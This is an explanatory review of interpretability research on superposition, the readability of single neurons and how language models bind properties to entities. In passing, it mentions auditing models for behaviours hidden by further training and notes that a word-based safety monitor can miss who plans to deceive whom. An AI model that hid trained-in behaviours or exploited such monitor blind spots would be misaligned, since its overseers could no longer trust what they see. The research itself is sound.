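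Most of the evidence that layers hold more concepts than they have dimensions is indirect. Garg and colleagues note that language models seem to need more concepts than dimensions, which is plausible, but nobody has a list of the concepts to count. The main support is the success of sparse autoencoders, but it is weaker than it looks because researchers choose the number of latents. An autoencoder can produce 32 latents from a circle that occupies only two dimensions, so getting 131,072 latents from 512 neurons doesn't show that there are 131,072 features. Shi and colleagues also review an argument from model size. If interference caused most of a model's error, doubling its width should roughly halve that error, since the squared overlap of random directions in $d$ dimensions averages $1/d$. Fits to real language models come close to this, with error proportional to $1/d^{0.91}$, but other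 mechanisms could produce a similar curve. Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the older evidence from neurons.

Newer tests look for a side effect of superposition. If a network computes with overlapping features, interference enters at every step and could build up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues argued that the network must therefore correct errors by damping small disturbances while letting real features through. Apollo Research's *Interim research report* found signs of this in GPT-2 in 2024, where small changes to a real activation had little effect on the output. But a general resistance to noise would produce the same result. A more specific prediction is that a network should respond more strongly to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of features.

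Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They took an activation from an early layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B, turned it towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and measured how far the activation near the end of the network moved. The angle at which this movement passed a set threshold marked the edge of the plateau. They found the edge for one direction, such as wealth, then for another, such as gender, and then for mixtures of the two. If $x$ and $y$ are the two parts of a push, each measured in units of what it takes to reach the edge along that direction alone, the edge fits the curve

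$$x^p + y^p = 1.$$

When $p = 2$, the curve is part of a circle, and mixtures have as much effect as pure directions. As $p$ increases, the curve bulges towards a square, and a mixture needs a larger push to have the same effect. A network can favour more directions than it has dimensions only if $p$ is above 2, because with $p = 2$ its sensitivity has the shape of an ellipsoid, which has only as many axes as the space has dimensions.

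| Directions tested | Mean *p* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts, from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| The most active autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
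| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for concepts also held in five other models, and $p$ fell steadily towards 2 as the researchers rotated the concept directions towards random ones. The differences between randomly paired texts are the most useful comparison because they are built in the same way as the concept directions and lack only a shared meaning.

The effect is small. At $p = 2.42$, an even mixture has to go about 6% further than a pure direction to reach the edge, compared with 41% if each direction had a separate threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think imperfect directions may hide a larger effect. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions whose cosine similarity to them was about 0.8.

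They also consider explanations that don't involve correcting interference. For example, real activations may lie on a curved surface, and the network may pull small departures back towards it. In preliminary searches for directions with the highest $p$, they found some that didn't otherwise behave like features, so a high $p$ doesn't show that a direction is a feature. The experiment also used only 33 concept directions, in a model with thousands of dimensions. A network whose features were all perpendicular could also produce a $p$ above 2 if each feature had a separate threshold. The test is therefore good evidence that these models treat some meaningful directions differently from their mixtures, but only indirect evidence that they have more features than dimensions.

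## Do single neurons have readable meanings?

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers must train before they can use its directions to study a model. MLP neurons are already part of the model, so researchers could skip this step if most neurons had meanings that people could read. Most researchers had given up on this idea by 2023, but several groups revived it in 2026.

### Why researchers turned away from neurons

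The most famous discouraging example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons puts two features on the same neuron if they rarely interfere. The pairing of cats with cars would then be nearly arbitrary, and knowing one of a neuron's meanings wouldn't help anyone guess the others.

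Superposition is only one possible explanation of polysemanticity, as the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so there is no superposition, yet each neuron's activation depends on both features.

Two audits of language models in 2023 suggested that few neurons have readable meanings. One, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. In the other, at Anthropic, the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

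Many researchers still hold this view. The textbook-style *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the move beyond single neurons as the field's consensus. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* supports the view with measurements on AlexNet, another early image classifier. Explanations built from AlexNet's neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those built from the directions in which its activations vary most.

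### Circuits built from neurons

Some of the evidence that single neurons lack readable meanings came from studying the wrong vector. An MLP computes a vector of neuron activations, then multiplies each activation by that neuron's fixed vector and sums the results to produce its output. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), earlier work had compared autoencoders with the entries of the output vector, not with the neuron activations. The output's entries are coordinates of the residual stream, where no function acts on each axis separately, so there was little reason to expect any single entry to have a meaning.

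Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison with the activations themselves, using a test of grammar. After "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should give "are" a higher score than "is". The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the gap between the two scores, left the neurons with the largest contributions unchanged and set all the others to their average values. If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron set to its average and 3.8 with only the chosen neurons unchanged, the circuit of chosen neurons has a faithfulness of 3.8/4 = 0.95. They also set only the chosen neurons to their averages to see whether the gap disappeared.

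Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output entries. They were still somewhat larger than autoencoder circuits until Arora and colleagues changed how they estimated contributions. The new method, RelP, replaces each non-linear step with multiplication by the factor that step applied to the current input, then traces contributions back through the network in one pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, and the autoencoders no longer had an advantage.

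This result is about sparsity, and two hundred neurons could control verb agreement even if nobody could say what any of them meant. A second experiment tested meaning more directly. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer, picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying the activations of one group at a time by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

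One neuron from the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. Its description was "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals".

The interventions show that the groups do roughly what their names suggest. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their good descriptions, so the experiment can't show how many neurons have them. Some labels are also imprecise. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the group for saying "Austin" includes one for words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

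### The vision evidence again

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that the field had misread its founding examples, including the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata now believes that this neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to a news site's summary of an MIT Technology Review article (*Media Monitor*, 2026).

Another example came from a 2020 paper that Cammarata worked on. In InceptionV1, a car detector seemed to feed into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no published circuit that does store and recover a feature this way.

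A retraining experiment by Cammarata is more informative than either example. Almost none of the neurons in the original InceptionV1's last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained the network with improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a separate neuron for each. If a shortage of neurons caused arbitrary mixing, the smallest versions should have had the strangest neurons instead.

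These findings contradict the superposition account of InceptionV1, although "easy to interpret" is Cammarata's judgement in an informal essay. They may also explain the AlexNet result, since AlexNet is older than InceptionV1 and lacks the same improvements.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns during training to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. Superposition doesn't require a neuron's meanings to develop from one another, so the two explanations make different predictions about training.

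It matters that Cammarata watched neurons develop, because a chain of small steps between concepts is weak evidence if someone thinks it up afterwards. With enough imagination, people can link almost any two concepts this way. A much better test would be to follow a random sample of neurons through training and write down in advance what would count as a related offshoot.

### Gated neurons and their two poles

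The neuron in the toy transformer computed one weighted sum and output zero if the sum was negative. Most current language models use a gated neuron called SwiGLU, which computes two weighted sums of its input $x$ and multiplies them after passing the first through a function called SiLU:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. In between, it dips as low as −0.28. The first sum therefore acts as a gate that turns the neuron on or off, and the second determines the sign of the activation when the neuron is on.

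Suppose that $g$ responds to drinks, that $u$ is positive for hot things and negative for cold ones, and that the neuron's fixed vector raises the score of "tea" and lowers that of "lemonade". With invented numbers:

| Text about | Gate, *g·x* | Second sum, *u·x* | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a hot drink | 2 | 3 | 5.3 |
| a cold drink | 2 | −3 | −5.3 |
| hot weather | −2 | 3 | −0.7 |
| cold weather | −2 | −3 | 0.7 |

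A negative activation subtracts the fixed vector, so for a cold drink the neuron raises "lemonade". The neuron has two poles, one for each sign, and each can have its own meaning. The last two rows result from the dip in SiLU, which gives cold weather a weak positive activation, the same sign as a hot drink. A researcher who looked only at strong activations would label the positive pole "hot drinks", but one who counted every positive activation would have to add "cold weather" and might call the neuron polysemantic.

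The same two decisions, how to treat the poles and weak activations, affect the most quoted number in Cammarata's essay. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% had no clear explanation. Because the audits count each pole separately, a neuron with two different meanings can count as two successes. If whether one pole has one main job is independent of whether the other does, both would have one in about 81% of neurons.

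Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how many of the weaker activations one includes. One neuron activates strongly on text about the Titanic, but its weaker activations extend to other voyages and to steam engines. The auditing tool can also report differences that don't exist. It assigned unrelated jobs to the Titanic neuron because it used only the preceding text, and in many of those cases the neuron was active because "boat" was about to come next.

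### Removing neurons and describing the rest

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, came out in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero. This raised the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, by 2.9%.

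Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues place above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This makes the two readings of the Titanic neuron less puzzling, since its weak activations affect the model less. Weak activations may still matter in some cases. The loss is an average over all tokens, so serious damage to a few of them, such as the key step of a calculation, would barely change it.

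Tigges and colleagues next studied what the strong activations do. They traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later neurons it affected, then grouped the activations by these small circuits, calling each group a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one whose effects were much larger than those of the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The method could still show that a neuron is polysemantic, and Tigges and colleagues say that some are.

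Finally, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

1. A second model read the description and a passage of text, and judged whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time.
2. The second model estimated the neuron's activation token by token. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions, and putting these estimates in place of its strong activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
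3. From the description, a model wrote new text to set off the neuron. The text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is the weakest because the alternative was random text. Few random passages mention Colorado, so a description as vague as "American places" might also have scored well. The other two tests are harder to pass with a vague description. The second test shows that the descriptions capture much of what the rest of the network uses, at least when the neuron is highly active.

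### What a neuron adds

All these descriptions depend at least partly on the texts that make a neuron fire. Researchers can also describe a neuron by its output, because it affects the residual stream only by adding or subtracting a multiple of its fixed vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, translated these vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a vector makes the model more likely to produce.

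One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". Judged only by its inputs, the neuron would look polysemantic. An older automatic description, based on when the neuron fires, doesn't mention the name. The neuron is also a real example of a negative pole, because its gate opens only when its activation is negative.

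Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. The John neuron passes the test even though its inputs share almost nothing except the name. A neuron with unrelated meanings at its two poles would also pass, because it can't be positive and negative at once.

Shone and Dunlap also addressed two other reasons for avoiding neurons. The first was that the same vector might mean different things in different layers. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The second was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. This was true, and they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, as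 in the Dallas circuit, so a fact can be both distributed and readable.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether such neurons are useful. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One would expect them to do less well than the classifiers if a concept such as "harmful" involves many neurons. The neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model by further training.

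### More neurons in bigger models

The 2.9% result came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, used the same 2.9% as a budget for 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to stay within it. Seventeen of the models were "dense", meaning that they have no router and use all their neurons on every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

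| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

This is consistent with the finding that activations are sparse, because a small share of the neurons can still be a large total. Each of the 286,000 neurons could still have a clear description, but no one could read that many descriptions to understand a single prediction.

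The rule used by Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or about 8%, but it also kept every neuron in another expert that the model uses on every token. inneratom-ai calculates that, with that expert included, the rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the budget. The model is still sparse, but less so than the 8% figure suggests.

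The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only computer code, every neuron in that expert will look like a code neuron. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and neurons then looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

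### What counts as one meaning

According to *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, researchers use at least five tests of whether a unit has a single meaning. They may check whether it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role or resists being split into smaller parts. A unit can pass one test and fail another. The John neuron, for example, has a short description, but the inputs it fires on don't form a coherent set, at least on the obvious reading of them.

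The 1.7% figure from 2023 and the 90% figure from 2026 don't contradict each other, because they come from different models, tools and definitions of success. Nobody can say how much of the rise is due to each of these differences. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that only two conditions define a single meaning: the unit corresponds to one variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further wouldn't improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. Tigges and colleagues came closest to testing the first condition with the modes they traced. The second depends on the level of detail the researcher chooses. For example, a neuron that responds to all cars has one meaning in an explanation of how a network tells cars from dogs, but several in an explanation of how it tells a taxi from a van.

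Cammarata says that the exact percentage matters little and that the important question is why things share a neuron. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

Other researchers doubt that the essay shows much. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

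These comments date from October, before the technical paper, and Potts's complaint is weaker now that descriptions have passed tests on a modern model. Hilton's still applies, because knowing what each neuron responds to is different from knowing how the model reaches its answers. The 0.01% and 90% figures could therefore both be roughly right. The Dallas circuit involved 257 neurons for one easy question, and the researchers explained 23 of them.

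The descriptions may also not hold for every kind of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation is most useful when it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing the neuron results on nonsense, on prompts designed to break a model's safety training and on patterns the model has to learn within the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues' factuality direction shows why such tests are needed, because it worked on short prompts but reversed during a conversation about chakras.

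### A crowded stream between uncrowded neurons

Most neurons could be readable even in a model that uses superposition. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects well-trained models with no spare capacity to pack extra features into the residual stream, but not into the MLP neurons.

Linsefors gives four reasons. Superposition in both places would create too much noise from interference. The drawbacks of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefits. A method that splits a model's weights into separate parts yielded fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. The residual stream also has a much greater need for compression.

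We can check the last reason with numbers from the largest Gemma 3 model. Its residual stream has 5,376 dimensions, and each of its 62 layers has 21,504 neurons, or four per dimension. If about 286,000 neurons are important for each token, the average is about 4,600 per layer, far fewer than each layer has. But all the layers write to the same stream, so there are about 53 important neurons for every dimension. The vectors they add must overlap heavily, although many may carry related information or matter only to the next few layers.

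This view fits most of the evidence on both sides. It allows for a large dictionary of overlapping directions in the stream, and for neurons that each add one recognizable thing. But it conflicts with the claim in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on the context. A result in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) also counts against it. The paper describes a language model built to have readable neurons, and a denser MLP trained to imitate that model's MLP. Each neuron in the denser MLP mixed about 150 of the readable ones. This shows that neurons can hold such mixtures, but the denser MLP had to copy another network's units, so it may not resemble one that learned from text in the usual way.

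Even if Linsefors is right about the neurons, the connections between them pass through the crowded stream. One neuron's direct effect on a later one depends on the dot product of the first neuron's output vector and the second's input weights, which is rarely zero in a crowded space. Turner and colleagues call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. It can be large even when the two neurons are never active on the same text. So someone with a perfect description of every neuron could still find a strong link in the weights, say between Colorado and password cracking, that the model never uses.

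## How can a vector say which property belongs to which thing?

Even an accurate list of the features active in a network doesn't show which features belong to the same thing. Suppose a network has one vector for each of "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", and represents a scene by adding the vectors for everything in it. A red square and a blue circle then give red + square + blue + circle, which is also the sum for a blue square and a red circle. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. It is just as serious for language, where "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" use the same three words.

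The network could instead have a separate direction for every combination, such as "red square". But 1,000 adjectives and 10,000 nouns make 10 million combinations. And if their directions are unrelated, what the network learns about red squares won't help it with red circles.

### Multiplying before adding

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying each colour by its shape and only then adding. The multiplication is the tensor product, written ⊗. For two vectors it gives a table of every entry of the first times every entry of the second, also known as the outer product. Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and let square be (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). The colour picks the row of the table and the shape picks the column, so it does no harm that red and square have the same numbers:

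$$\text{red}\otimes\text{square}+\text{blue}\otimes\text{circle}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{red}\otimes\text{circle}+\text{blue}\otimes\text{square}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the table from the left by the vector for red gives the shape of the red thing. The result is (1, 0), the vector for square, in the first scene and (0, 1), the vector for circle, in the second.

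When colours have overlapping vectors, such as (1, 0) for red and (1, 1) for orange, reading the table requires vectors different from the colours' own, just as overlapping features need separate probes. Multiplying the table by red's vector gives a mixture of both shapes, while multiplying it by (1, −1) gives only the shape of the red thing. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) gives the general rule that such reading vectors exist whenever none of the vectors to be told apart is a weighted sum of the others.

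The method works for any structure that pairs roles with fillers. A role is a place in the structure, such as "subject", and a filler is whatever occupies it, such as "cats". The drawback is that the tables grow quickly when one structure is nested inside another. If every role and every word has a code of 100 numbers, "cats chase dogs" needs a table of 10,000 numbers. In "Ann thinks that cats chase dogs", that table fills a role in a larger sentence, which needs a million numbers. One more level of nesting takes 100 million.

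Vector symbolic architectures avoid this growth by compressing each product to the length of the vectors being bound. In one simple version, each code is a random list of +1s and −1s, and binding multiplies two lists entry by entry, which keeps only the diagonal of Smolensky's table. If "red" is bound to "square", multiplying the result by "red" again recovers "square", since every entry of "red" squares to 1. Any other pairs in the sum become noise, so the result is compared with each known shape to find the best match. With 1,000 entries and ten pairs, the correct shape gets a dot product of around 1,000, while the noise is typically around 100. With several hundred pairs, a wrong shape often has the highest dot product. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that all the major architectures of this kind are special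 cases of a tensor product followed by a linear map.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not give a new explanation of thought. Human thought is systematic, in that anyone who can understand "Ann loves Bob" can also understand "Bob loves Ann". A system of symbols explains this because it builds both sentences from the same parts by the same rule. A network without such parts might learn both sentences, but it could also learn only one, so it doesn't explain why people who understand one also understand the other. A network with such parts does explain this, but only by implementing a symbol system, so its vectors are an implementation detail, like a computer's wiring, and not part of the psychological explanation.

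Smolensky's reply, limitivism, which he still defends with McCoy and other colleagues, is that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice. On this view, an explanation needs symbols, but one that used only symbols would get some of the network's behaviour wrong. The random lists of +1s and −1s are an example, since they work like a table of symbols with ten pairs but break down with hundreds.

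The reply shows that a network can have systematic codes. It doesn't show that training produces them.

### Tags on separate tokens

A language model has an easier task than the network with one vector per scene, because each token has its own vector. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA-30B short texts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked for each person's city. They hypothesized that the model adds a tag, or binding ID, to each vector, with one matching pair of tags for "Alice" and "France" and another for "Bob" and "Thailand". The model would then answer by finding the country whose tag matches the person's.

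They averaged the difference between the second country's vector and the first's over 500 samples. The countries average out, which leaves the difference between the tags. They could then swap the tags by adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's.

| Tags swapped on | Correct about first person | Correct about second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
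| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags reversed the answers, and swapping both restored them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Adding tags works only because the rows are separate. With tags *a* and *b*, the four rows are Alice + *a*, France + *a*, Bob + *b* and Thailand + *b*. If we added them all into one vector, we would get Alice + France + Bob + Thailand + 2*a* + 2*b*, which is also the sum if Alice lives in Thailand and Bob in France. No single row contains the pairing, which depends on which rows share a tag.

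The tags also carry over between tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, tags measured on texts about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for tags measured on the task itself and 33% for chance. Feng and Steinhardt found tags in every sufficiently large model from two families, but they also describe a question-answering task that a model solved in another way.

### Position, content and pointers

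The tags seem to record order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports a subspace that encodes whether an item came first, second or third in the text, and changing the activations there changes which items the model pairs. This is consistent with another of Feng and Steinhardt's results, that moving the vectors to new positions hardly affected the answers. They moved the vectors after the model had tagged them, so each vector kept its original tag.

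A number works well for two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of 20. A shorter example shows their design. The first text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers ran both, then copied the last token's vector from the second run into the first, just before the model looks up its answer. The new answer depends on what that vector contains:

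| Content of the copied vector | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| Position: the second clause | jam |
| The name in the question: Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the answer: pie | pie |
| None of these | tea |

The model needs the pointer to answer questions like "Who loves tea?" The row for "Tim" comes before "tea", so it can't contain any information about tea, and a search for the row that goes with tea would not find it. An earlier step has to locate Tim and pass on a pointer. To check that the copied vector held a pointer and not the finished answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied it from a second text whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the first. The model didn't answer "cod", which is what one would expect if the vector pointed to a word that wasn't there. When they copied the vector one layer later, after the lookup, the model did answer "cod".

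In Google's Gemma 2 2B, position almost completely determined the answer for the first and last clauses. In the middle, the model relied more on names and pointers. Position accounted for only about 20% of answers there, and many of the rest came from neighbouring clauses. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also found that position works at the ends of a list and works less well in the middle, though again in Gemma 2 2B.

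Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula that combines the three mechanisms to predict the probability of each answer after copying. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 means its probabilities are identical to the model's. The scores measure agreement with the model, not how often answers are correct. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for giving every clause the same probability. Comparing 0.95 with 0.44 exaggerates the importance of names and pointers, because the exact-position formula puts all its probability on one clause, which the measure penalizes heavily. Position alone scored about 0.76 when the formula could spread probability to nearby clauses, so this spreading explains more of the gain than the other two mechanisms together.

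The experiment also makes the three mechanisms lead to different answers. In ordinary text they all lead to the same answer, so a blurred position does less harm. Long texts may be an exception. When the researchers put up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the clauses, information about position nearly vanished for the first half of the list, apart from the first clause, and names became less effective too. They suggest this may be why models often miss facts in the middle of long documents.

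Other work locates these mechanisms inside the network. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds separate subspaces for order and content in the vectors that attention compares. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) gave models texts in which each person has several properties, such as a city of birth and a current city. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the vectors for the cities formed a grid, with the person's number along one axis and the relation's number along the other. The grid partly reflects their method, a regression fitted to those two numbers, so their interventions are better evidence. The score for "Berlin" was highest when its vector was in the cell for the right person and relation, and it fell as they moved the vector away. Equally strong changes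 in random directions had little effect on accuracy.

### Whole sentences in one vector

Separate rows don't help when one row has to summarize a sentence. McCoy and colleagues looked at the vector for the full stop, the first position where a language model has seen the whole sentence. They fitted an equation to it,

$$h \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b,$$

in which training chooses a vector $f$ for each filler, a vector $r$ for each role, the matrix $W$ and the offset $b$. The researchers have to supply the list of roles. They also trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from the real vector, then gave it the equation's vector instead. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder still got every word right in all seven language models tested. An equation that gave every word the same role did much worse.

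The equation could still succeed by learning an unrelated vector for each combination, such as "spy as subject". McCoy and colleagues therefore left some combinations out of its training. In nearly every test, the equation predicted those combinations far better than chance, which it couldn't do unless the model itself combined words and roles in a regular way.

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b uses this structure on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. When they replaced the input's vectors at every layer with vectors computed from the equation, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. They then edited single parts. For example, when the input was −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the vector for 3 in its role and added the vector for 8 in the same role, and the model's answer usually changed from −14 to −34. Across 31 kinds of edit, 90.3% of edits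 succeeded. They take the failures as support for limitivism, although an imperfect equation would also make some edits fail.

Their other argument for limitivism has a similar weakness. On more complex sentences, the decoder reconstructed 71% from GPT-OSS's own middle-layer vectors but 96% from vectors computed with the equation. They conclude that the model has a noisy version of an exact structure. But the equation's vectors are computed from the correct words and roles, so they can contain information that the model's vectors have lost.

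Zhang and McCoy fitted the same kind of equation to sentences of one fixed form. It explained over 90% of the variation in vectors from three embedding models, compared with over 60% for three language models. They could calculate linear probes for the subject, verb and object from the equation alone, and these were mostly as accurate as trained probes.

A method that lists concepts can easily miss this information. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to find who did what to whom, and succeeded almost every time with the full residual stream of three models. The probes did worse on the part of the stream that the Jacobian lens translates into words than on a random subspace of the same size. A safety monitor that relied on those words might report "model", "user" and "deceive" without showing who plans to deceive whom.

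### Varied data

Networks learn binding from their training data and may fail to. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on made-up texts that pair entities with attributes, then swapped the tags as Feng and Steinhardt had. The swap changed the answer every time when the vocabulary was large and any word could be an entity or an attribute. It changed the answer 23% of the time when the vocabulary had only five words, and 44% of the time when each word had been only an entity or only an attribute in training and the test reversed these roles.

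Attention wasn't necessary, because a plain MLP also reached 100%. But the MLP's input placed the tokens side by side in one long vector, so each item still had its own position.

In a second task, networks had to continue patterns such as ABA or ABB with new words. When each word always played the same role in training, the networks still solved ordinary test problems almost perfectly, but swapping their internal codes for A and B had almost no effect. They had learned which words go where, which was enough to solve the problems without a general rule. McCoy and colleagues cite a similar failure in networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject, which often made mistakes when it was an object. Fodor and Pylyshyn were therefore right that a neural network's design doesn't guarantee systematic thought, though sufficiently varied training data seems able to produce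 much of it.

### Lists and trees

Klein argues that transformers don't process language as people do. The argument depends on a ranking of formats. In a "sublinear" format, such as a set, the items have no order. A "linear" format, such as a list, puts them in one order. A "supralinear" format, such as a tree, has further relations among them. ("Linear" here means "in a line" and doesn't refer to directions or weighted sums.) Klein thinks cognitive science has shown that human language needs supralinear formats, and places transformers no higher than linear. Klein therefore concludes that they model the text they learned from and not the human abilities behind it. Klein stands by the argument but calls the paper a draft and is not entirely happy with it.

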